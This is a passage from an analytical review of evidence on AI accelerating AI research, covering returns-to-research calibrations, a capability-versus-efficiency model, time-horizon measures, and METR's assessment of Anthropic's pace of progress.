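| Growth of research effort | 3-fold a year | A guess based on total staff and the world's supply of AI chips; leaves out AI labour |
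| ECI points from better algorithms | 6.5 | Estimated from compute; assumes that gains don't depend on scale |
| Uplift in February 2025 | None | An assumption; studies disagreed |
| Uplift in 2026 | 4-fold | Staff's own estimate, probably much too high |
| Gain in ability | 16 ECI points | Measured for Claude Opus 4.8, but the uplift figure is for Claude Mythos Preview |
| Effect of uplift on research effort | One for one | An assumption; research also needs compute |

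Changing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency can by itself reverse the conclusion. The next table changes only that rate, using the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list.

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency | Covers | r | Threshold per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold a year | Pretraining, small scale | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold a year | Pretraining, frontier scale | 0.83 | 18% |
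| 3-fold a year | Pretraining | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold a year | Entire process | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold a year | Entire process | 2.1 | 7% |

At the 10-fold rate the threshold is 7%, and the reported 9% is above it. Taken literally, the loop would already be sustaining itself.

But the 9% treats a rise in staff output as an equal rise in research effort.

If people account for a third of research spending and σ is 1, a fourfold uplift multiplies research effort by 1.6. That is 2.9% per point, well below every threshold in the table. At the 10-fold rate, staff would need about a 34-fold uplift to reach the threshold.

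Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate, without asking staff, how much research effort responds to each ECI point. Older studies of the trade-off between training and inference imply that one ECI point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more inference compute. Multiplying this by inference compute's share of research spending gives the response. For the response to reach 15%, inference would have to take up between half and all of a company's research budget. Cunningham and colleagues think its share is still low compared with the shares of staff and experiments.

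Other considerations make acceleration more plausible. The 9% is an average over 16 points, and recent points have probably added more than early ones. If the uplift was only 1.5-fold after the first ten points and then rose to fourfold over the last six, each of those six would have added about 18%, above the 15% threshold. The formula also leaves out the money that better models earn, which pays for more chips and data. Counting those would make acceleration easier, although it would no longer be acceleration on fixed compute.

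Chan and colleagues conclude that the gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They cite this same calibration, so their conclusion is not independent evidence. The calibration uses only figures available by September 2026, so later measurements could change the result.

### Narrow ability and temporary spurts

The loop only requires AI to get better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow ability, which is the ability to improve algorithms, from broad ability, which is the ability to do economically valuable work in general. Narrow ability could accelerate without broad ability, because a computer can check within minutes or hours whether a change makes a program faster. Much other work has no such test, and the data for learning it may be scarce. Progress might therefore be rapid in software, mathematics and computational chemistry but slow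 in messier fields.

Broad ability accelerates only if it keeps responding to better algorithms. Suppose a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of discovery by 1.2%, so efficiency accelerates. If the same gain also makes broad ability 0.3% less responsive to further gains, the net figure is 1.2 minus 0.3, or 0.9, which is below the 1 needed for acceleration. Progress in broad ability then slows even as the algorithms improve faster and faster.

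The calibration can't detect this, because it uses the ECI for both kinds of ability. Spillovers could also close the gap. An AI that is good only at improving benchmark scores might discover a method that lets models learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field.

Even narrow acceleration may not last. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 10 times as efficient cuts the total compute by a factor of 1.8. Making it 100 times as efficient cuts the total by a factor of 1.98, and no further improvement can cut it by more than a factor of 2. While the process AI can improve still uses much of the compute, the three-factor condition may hold and progress may accelerate. Once the other process dominates, the acceleration ends unless AI learns to improve that one too.

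Some improvements also have a low ceiling. Code that already uses half of a chip's top speed can at most become twice as fast. Better filtering of pretraining text also looks like a one-time gain. This matters if most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, an argument that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Data for later stages of training may be easier to keep producing, since AI can help design the tasks that models are trained on.

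A spurt and a lasting acceleration would look the same at first, because the condition describes only the loop's current strength. Cunningham and colleagues suggest recording which kinds of algorithms benefit most from AI's help. They expect the largest gains where results take little compute to check, such as in making models run faster, and smaller gains in designing new types of network, where a proper test may take a large training run.

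## The share of research tasks AI can do, and the cost of doing them

The three-factor condition treats AI's ability as a single quantity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits it into *capability*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and *efficiency*, the amount of research that a unit of inference compute delivers on those tasks. In Tadepalli's model, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough, and extra improvement in one can't make up for too little in the other.

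### Why many weak researchers may not equal a strong one

The idea production function adds all research effort into one number, so enough weak researchers can always match a strong one. Tadepalli's counterexample is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If research effort is a single quantity, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. More students can run more experiments, but that won't help if none of them can tell which experiments are worth running.

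Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks, some of which weak researchers (or weak AIs) can't do, however many of them there are. Within each task, an AI that does the work brilliantly still counts the same as one that does it adequately at a fraction of the cost. Tadepalli finds this assumption easier to accept for one task than for research as a whole. That seems fair for debugging, but less so for choosing research directions. An AI with better research taste than any human would count only as an efficiency gain, so the model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman taste.

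### Dividing people and chips between tasks

A company has H human researchers and a fixed stock of chips. People can do every task, while AI can do only a certain share of them. On that share, the chips supply as much work as X human researchers would, and more efficient software raises X without any new chips. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so neglecting one task holds back the rest. (This is a different σ from the one that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure, which was between experimental compute and research labour.)

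The company then assigns people and chips to maximise research. While AI labour is plentiful, people should do only what AI can't. Suppose there are 100 researchers and enough chips to do the work of 900 more. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the 100 people do the other 10%, every task gets the same amount of labour, and research effort is 1,000. If AI can do 95% of the tasks, research effort is still 1,000, because only 50 people are needed for the tasks AI can't do, and the other 50 are most useful working alongside the chips on tasks it can.

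Up to the point where AI's share of tasks equals X / (H + X), research effort is:

R = [share^(1/σ) × X^ρ + (1 − share)^(1/σ) × H^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Beyond that point it is H + X. Tadepalli gives no worked examples, but putting numbers into the formula, with σ at 0.61 as in the calibration, shows how the two margins interact. Research effort here is a multiple of what the same people would achieve without AI.

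| AI labour per human researcher | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

In the 50% column, where only efficiency improves, going from 100 AI workers per person to 1,000 barely raises research effort, because the half of the work that only people can do limits the total.

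In the top row, only capability improves. With 10 AI workers per person, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because no AI workers are free to do the newly automated tasks. The stock of chips is fixed, unlike capital in models of a whole economy, so the only way to get more AI workers is to reduce the compute each one needs.

### The ceiling when AI labour is unlimited

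The bottom row follows from a simpler formula:

ceiling = (1 − share)^(−1/(1 − σ)) × H

If σ is zero, the tasks have to advance in step, and automating half of them only doubles research because people still have to do the other half. If σ is 0.61, plentiful automated work also partly makes up for scarce human work, so automating half the tasks multiplies research by 5.9.

The same formula gives these ceilings at other values of σ:

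| Share of tasks AI can do | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 | σ = 0.83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 | 59 |
| 80% | 5 | 25 | 62 | 13,000 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 366 | 760,000 |

σ matters this much because it appears in an exponent, 1/(1 − σ). The exponent is 1 when σ is zero, 2.6 when σ is 0.61 and 5.9 when σ is 0.83, and it rises without limit as σ approaches 1. If AI could do 90% of research tasks, that would allow a tenfold increase in research effort if σ is zero, but an increase of several hundred thousand times if σ is 0.83.

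No one has estimated σ between research tasks, so Tadepalli doesn't have a measured value either. The 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation across the economy. Similar models use values from 0.5 to 0.67, which their builders based on how easily machines replace workers according to national statistics. Tadepalli's simulations allow values from 0 to 0.83.

### Two conditions for self-sustaining acceleration

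Research effort feeds into the idea production function as before, and r is again the returns to research. Two more elasticities connect technology back to research. When A rises by 1%, each chip does η% more research work, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%. Progress keeps accelerating with no growth in people or chips only if both of these hold:

efficiency returns = r × η > 1

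capability returns = r × μ / (1 − σ) > 1

The smaller of the two determines how quickly progress accelerates in the long run. When η is 1, the efficiency condition is the familiar one that r exceeds 1. The capability condition is that doubling cumulative research effort at least doubles the ceiling.

Unlike Whitfill and Wu's model, Tadepalli's allows explosive progress even when σ and θ are both below 1, because the human share of the work keeps shrinking instead of staying fixed. As that share shrinks, the limit on progress rises. But AI never does every task in the model, so it is unsuited to a world in which AI does all AI research. Tadepalli notes that some experts expect that world within a few years.

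### From time horizons to a share of research

Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks, so outsiders can't count how many of them AI can do. Tadepalli infers the growth in the share AI can do from *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on software and research tasks, gave AI models the same tasks, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, puts the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161.

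Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer. AI's share of research is then the fraction of all research hours that go into tasks shorter than the horizon. For the long tasks, Tadepalli assumes a Pareto distribution, in which the fraction of hours in tasks longer than T is proportional to T^(−k). The estimate of k, 1.31, comes from tasks on which METR timed people. Since 2^(−1.31) is about 0.4, each doubling of the horizon leaves people with about 40% of the work they had before, whether the horizon goes from 4 to 8 hours or from 4 to 8 months.

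Only part of the horizon's growth counts. Tadepalli attributes 46% of it to better algorithms and the rest to bigger training runs, which a company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep enlarging. In logarithms, the horizon grows by 1.93 a year (about sevenfold) and staff at leading AI companies by 0.86 (about 2.4-fold). The calculation is then:

capability returns = 1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93 / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

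The 0.39 is 1 − σ, and the published figure of 3.45 comes from unrounded inputs. If that figure is right, each doubling of cumulative research effort cuts the human share of the work by a factor of about 2.5 and raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

The margin is much smaller for efficiency. Tadepalli puts its growth at 0.92 a year, or 2.5-fold, which gives efficiency returns of 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. Half the weight in the 0.92 goes to the fall in the price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, after subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half goes to three of the disputed estimates of training progress. One of these, which counts only the gains that don't depend on scale, is 0.09. Dropping it and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise the efficiency returns to 1.26.

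### What the simulations show

Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 200,000 times.

| | Baseline | Median | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| The smaller of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44 to 2.21 | 49% |

Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, since it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the smaller of the two in 80% of simulations. (The median for capability is well below the baseline because the ranges for k and σ extend further down than up.)

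Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether progress accelerates, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. Progress accelerated in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, but in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

Knowing σ would remove only 2%, which is surprising given how much σ changes the ceilings. It would remove so little because capability returns are so high at baseline that they would still be 1.35 if σ were zero. So σ greatly affects how much research a given level of automation allows, but has much less effect on whether the acceleration sustains itself.

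Tadepalli concludes that a government trying to slow AI progress could target efficiency. At baseline, cutting the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough to prevent an explosion. But the interval runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so nobody could tell whether a cut of that size was necessary or had worked.

### Fifteen long tasks

The estimate of k is based on 15 tasks that take people more than four hours, the longest of which takes 18.5 hours. The estimate rises from 0.52 with a cut-off of one hour to 0.73 with two hours and 1.31 with four. If the distribution had a Pareto tail, the cut-off would make little difference.

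The sample also leaves out most long work. METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the length of the others, which Tadepalli excludes. Several of the remaining tasks had an eight-hour limit. Because the sample has no month-long projects, long work looks rarer than it is, and the estimate of k is too high. The highest value in Tadepalli's range, 1.87, comes from open-source programming jobs and is too high for the same reason, since METR had asked the programmers for jobs of two hours or less. If k is 0.52, the capability returns are about 1.4, and they fall below 1 if k is below 0.38.

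A stronger assumption is that the elasticities stay constant forever, which means that the last tasks are no harder to automate than the earlier ones. If 2% of research always needs a person, the ceiling is about 23,000 times the human-only level when σ is 0.61, and 50 times when σ is zero. Either ceiling would end the acceleration, although the higher one is so high that it would make little practical difference.

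### The missing experiments

All the compute in the model is inference compute, so a shortage of chips never delays experiments, and the company never has to divide its compute between running AI researchers and testing their ideas. Tadepalli acknowledges this and describes the paper as a theory of how AI labour can contribute to an explosion, not a full account of what compute does.

The omission also raises the estimated returns. While efficiency was improving, companies were rapidly adding experimental compute as well as staff. The baseline divides by the growth of staff alone, so it credits staff with progress that compute helped produce. Ho and Whitfill's weighting, with two thirds on compute, puts the growth of research effort at 1.15 a year instead of 0.86. Tadepalli uses 1.15 only as the upper end of a range. If it were the baseline, the efficiency returns would fall to 0.80 and the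 capability returns to 2.6, and the model would predict that progress slows down.

Other ways of counting staff give higher estimates of efficiency returns. The number of research and engineering staff across the whole AI sector grows by only about 23% a year. If progress at the leading companies depends on all of them, efficiency returns could be above 4.

### Time horizons as a measure of research

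The calculation uses only the growth rate of the horizon, so some well-known problems with time horizons matter less here. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for errors in the human completion times. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. The choice of a 50% success rate is not critical either. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, points out that horizons at 80% success are much shorter but double at almost the same rate.

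A more technical objection is that difficulty doesn't rise evenly with task length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, find that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, but that above 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. On METR's figures, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5, and nearly half of that increase, on a logarithmic scale, was below 30 minutes. But growth didn't slow down above 30 minutes. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes in about nine months, doubling roughly every four months.

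The level of the horizon is much harder to estimate. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly all the tasks. In Tadepalli's fitted distribution, a 12-hour horizon would mean that AI could do 82% of research, with an interval from 49% to 98%.

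A more serious doubt is that a task's length may not determine whether AI can do it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, which excludes choosing a research direction. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's latest update, which added tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If work of this kind stays hard to automate whatever its length, the human share won't shrink as the horizon grows.

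Data from real work also suggest shorter horizons. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observes in its own research at 80% success, and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect Tadepalli's result, but Naam finds that the gap widened between June and October 2026. That is a short period, and the capability condition would still hold if the horizon grew much more slowly. With the other inputs at baseline, it fails only if the horizon takes more than about 15 months to double.

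Forecasters have a harder problem when they need to know which time horizon amounts to automation. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used time horizons to predict when an AI company would rather give up its human programmers than its AI ones. After METR published the faster trend, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of the change came from Kokotajlo lowering the horizon he thought such an AI would need, from three years to one year at 80% success.

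By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". It was unclear whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed about whether the trend would steepen. They added forecasts based on uplift and on revenue, and got similar dates from all three. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also favours direct measures such as uplift, on the grounds that the time horizon is probably "too poorly defined" to determine how quickly automation proceeds. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, brought their forecast of AI that outperforms the best human researchers forward to 2027 because of an estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving.

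## How much faster Anthropic's models are improving

That estimate came from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic in the late summer and autumn of 2026. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one would not have surprised them.

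Most of the models of AI research predict the pace of progress from its inputs. METR looked at the pace itself, so its estimate doesn't depend on r or σ, although explaining the estimate or projecting it forward does.

### What METR could see

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the work and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

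Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, compute figures for different training stages, its own analyses of AI's uplift, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that the evaluators neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

Besides the scores of those models, METR learned when most employees had gained access to each model, which puts unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that once the internal models are on the graph, the results can no longer be read as a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, with no other change of pace. The public models alone can be read that way.

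### Fitting a trend to a capabilities index

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI includes some internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's. In METR's main analysis, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and presumably the choice of where the faster trend begins, which can matter a lot. In Anthropic's own analysis from April, growth sped up by a factor of 1.9 (from 15.5 points a year to 28.8) with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and by a factor of 4.3 (from 15.7 to 67.4) with the break one model later, at Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had very few models after the break at that time. METR had another half year of models,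 which made a lasting change look more likely than a one-time jump.

A deeper problem is that saying progress doubled assumes a point near the top of the scale represents as much improvement as a point lower down. Whether it does depends on how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. Under other assumptions about that distribution, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. More benchmark results of the same kind may not settle which assumption is right.

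When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations are that Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Anthropic's models also improved fairly slowly before late 2025, which makes their later progress look faster by comparison.

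The benchmark evidence alone therefore supports "faster" much better than it supports "twice as fast". METR's headline figure is a judgement that also draws on other evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with it.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

Anthropic's models seemed to jump ahead in the spring of 2026. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) considers whether this was because Anthropic was catching up with competitors, using more training compute, getting better at the particular skills that agents need, or already benefiting from AI's help with research.

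METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. The 80% is a subjective guess, which METR calls substantially uncertain. METR had data on headcount as well as compute, but Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that AI lets people run many experiments they used to skip because implementing an idea took a day or two.

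The second researcher's account raises a difficulty because the extra experiments need chips. Denain and Wu found that final training runs take only a minority of research compute, so experimental compute could have grown much faster than before even if training compute didn't.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this is what a sensible company would do. The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation:

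software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

If AI doubles what researchers can do, each chip becomes more useful, so the company should double its experimental compute too. Progress then doubles, with 55% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) coming from labour and 45% from compute. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44 percentage points for AI's direct contribution and 36 for the extra chips.

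The calculation assumes that Anthropic can get more chips for experiments without paying a higher price or taking them from more valuable uses. That's doubtful when chips are scarce, and if experimental compute grew less than AI labour did, AI deserves more of the credit. AI is arguably behind the whole 80%, because without its help Anthropic might never have bought those chips or moved them to research. But the smaller number is the better one for estimating what AI could do with a fixed supply of chips.

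### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI ...".

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions make them harder to check. METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasons. According to Brinsa, METR wrote that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

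Anthropic's redactions affect some conclusions more than others. Readers can see the benchmark trend and how far it moves under different assumptions, but not METR's reasons for crediting most of the current acceleration to AI or the analysis behind its finding that no bottleneck is in sight. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers are also very unsure how to put it together. The public evidence therefore gives some support to the doubling, but the 80% is the opinion of well-informed people.

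### What Anthropic's own figures count

Anthropic has published several much larger numbers, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | Share of research and development work that Claude led, under human supervision |
| 8-fold by the second quarter of 2026 | Code per contributor per day, compared with 2021 to 2024 |
| Over 45-fold by the third quarter of 2026 | Code per engineer per day, compared with 2024 |
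| 4-fold in spring 2026 | Staff's estimates of the uplift from Claude Mythos Preview |
| 12-fold in October 2026 | Staff's estimates of the uplift from the best internal model |

The 26% comes from a post Anthropic published in September 2026 on measuring the pace of AI development, and it relies on ratings by the company's own models. It is a share of work, not a speed. If Claude had taken over 26% of the hours people used to work, and did nothing else, the same staff could work 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work people lead, or smaller, because some of what Claude leads may be work nobody would have bothered to do before.

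Mowshowitz quotes Todd's projection that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that full automation might be close by the end of that year. Extrapolating from this rise is uncertain because its two data points, six months apart, fit many curves. A straight line gives 51% in February 2027 and 100% in February 2028. An S-curve, in which the odds keep growing by the same factor every six months, gives over 90% by February 2027. Neither curve accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are the hardest to hand over.

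The 12-fold figure comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence. The 4-fold figure is older. Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that it was very unlikely to be right. His own low-confidence guess at the time was about 1.55-fold.

Under Greenblatt's formula, with compute unchanged, a 4-fold uplift makes software progress 2.1 times as fast, while a 1.55-fold uplift makes it only 1.3 times as fast. Yet when Anthropic released the 4-fold figure, it described the acceleration of its overall progress as "well short of" a doubling. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless staff overestimated their uplift or compute matters more than the formula assumes. The October poll has the same problem, because a 12-fold uplift implies progress 3.9 times as fast, about double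 METR's estimate.

### How far to trust a staff survey

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already criticised Anthropic's use of staff surveys in May 2026. That survey was about replacement rather than uplift. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it, and used the answers as its main evidence that the model couldn't automate research.

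The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 45%. Five of the 16 participants chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted only those five to discuss their answers, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. Employees also learned from the survey's title and introduction what the company would use it for, and one heading referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

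Most of these flaws would make the models look weaker than they were, so they don't show that the uplift surveys are too high. Another of METR's criticisms applies to both kinds of survey. From its own randomised trials with programmers, METR doubts that people can judge accurately how AI affects their work. (METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, on the strength of other evidence.)

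METR also objected to the question itself. If AI did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could be far faster even though no researcher had lost their job to a model. METR suggested tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on research inputs instead.

### From more code to more research

Lines of code are at least countable, but writing code is only part of research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time on it, that AI makes coding u times as fast and helps with nothing else, and that people then divide their time as well as they can. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between coding and the rest of a researcher's work, and v is the resulting uplift, then:

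v = (½ + ½u^(σ−1))^(1/(σ−1))

increase in code = u^σ × v^(1−σ)

When σ is 1, people keep spending half their time on code, and the uplift is the square root of the increase in code, which is 2.8 for the 8-fold figure. The next table shows the uplift implied by Anthropic's two code figures for other values of σ.

| σ between coding and other work | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Research uplift | Coding speed-up needed for 45 times the code | Research uplift |
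|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 | 2.7 | 550 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 8 | 2.8 | 45 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.9 | 23 | 12 |

When people produce 8 times as much code, the estimated uplift is almost the same whatever the value of σ, which measures how easily code can replace other work. If σ is low, coding must have become extremely fast for people to produce that much code, and they now have most of their day free for everything else. If σ is high, a modest speed-up in coding was enough to make them spend nearly all their time on it.

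This result does not hold at 45 times the code, where the uplift could be anything from 3.7 to 12. The 45-fold figure comes from an Anthropic securities filing that the news site *Infobae* reported in October 2026. It has a different baseline from the 8-fold figure and may count different people, so output did not necessarily rise more than fivefold in one quarter.

All of these uplifts assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If AI takes twice as many lines to do the same job, 8 times the code does only 4 times the work, and at a σ of 1 the uplift falls from 2.8 to 2. People also ask AI for charts, tests and small tools that they would never have written by hand. Some are useful, but the calculation counts them as much as the code for a new training method. The calculation also leaves out AI's help with reading, planning and interpreting results, which could make the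 uplifts too low.

Greenblatt's formula then reduces the 2.8 to 1.8 for software progress, if experimental compute stays the same. So an 8-fold increase in code is roughly compatible with METR's doubling.

### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Whether the true figure is 1.8 or 2 matters mainly because Anthropic wrote a factor of 2 into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the July 2026 version as setting two conditions for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

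According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2, but the private version that METR read was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

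In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, interpreted METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

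METR's doubling doesn't quite settle whether current models would meet the policy's threshold. METR compared recent progress with a 19-month period that included a slow stretch, while the policy uses the *fastest* sustained rate, a harder standard. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone has raised the pace to 1.8 times the old one, or to about 1.4 times on Tadepalli's accounting. But the policy counts expected progress, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met without resolving any of this. Its declaration therefore adds little to what METR found about the present pace.

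### From a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year

Cotra argues that doubling overall progress is much more significant than it sounds, because researchers must have sped up far more than twofold.

Progress in AI comes partly from better algorithms and partly from larger training runs. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, better algorithms had to account for all of the acceleration. If algorithms accounted for half of the earlier progress, they would now need to improve three times as fast as before, and if they accounted for two thirds, 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight, sets σ to 1 and assumes no unusual growth in experimental compute. Under these assumptions, the labour uplift is the square of the algorithmic speedup, which gives a range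 of 4 to 9.

Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must be even higher by now. Cotra estimates that it is about 10-fold, with a lot of uncertainty, and notes that this is close to the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's staff. A 10-fold uplift is like giving each researcher ten days to work for every day that passes, rather than hiring nine more people per researcher.

In the last step, progress compounds because better models speed up researchers further, and those researchers then make better models sooner. Cotra concludes that if this continues, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within a year.

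A simple series shows how such reasoning can yield a figure of one year. Suppose the pace doubles again with each year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace. At today's doubled pace, the next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and the whole infinite series adds up to twelve months. But Anthropic needed about two years' worth of progress at the old pace for its first doubling. If each further doubling needs the same amount, the steps take 12, 6 and 3 months and so on, and the series lasts two years. If the next doubling needs one year's worth but each one after it needs three times as much progress as the one before, the steps take 6, 9 and 13.5 months, and the acceleration fades.

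#### Diminishing returns

METR's data cover only one change of pace, which is not enough to show which series applies. The idea production function shows roughly what even a constant doubled pace would require. In the long run, algorithmic efficiency can grow twice as fast only if research effort also grows twice as fast, whatever r is. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that effort was tripling every year, so it would have to grow ninefold a year instead. If staff and chips keep growing as before and labour has half the weight, AI's uplift must also rise ninefold every year to sustain the doubled pace.

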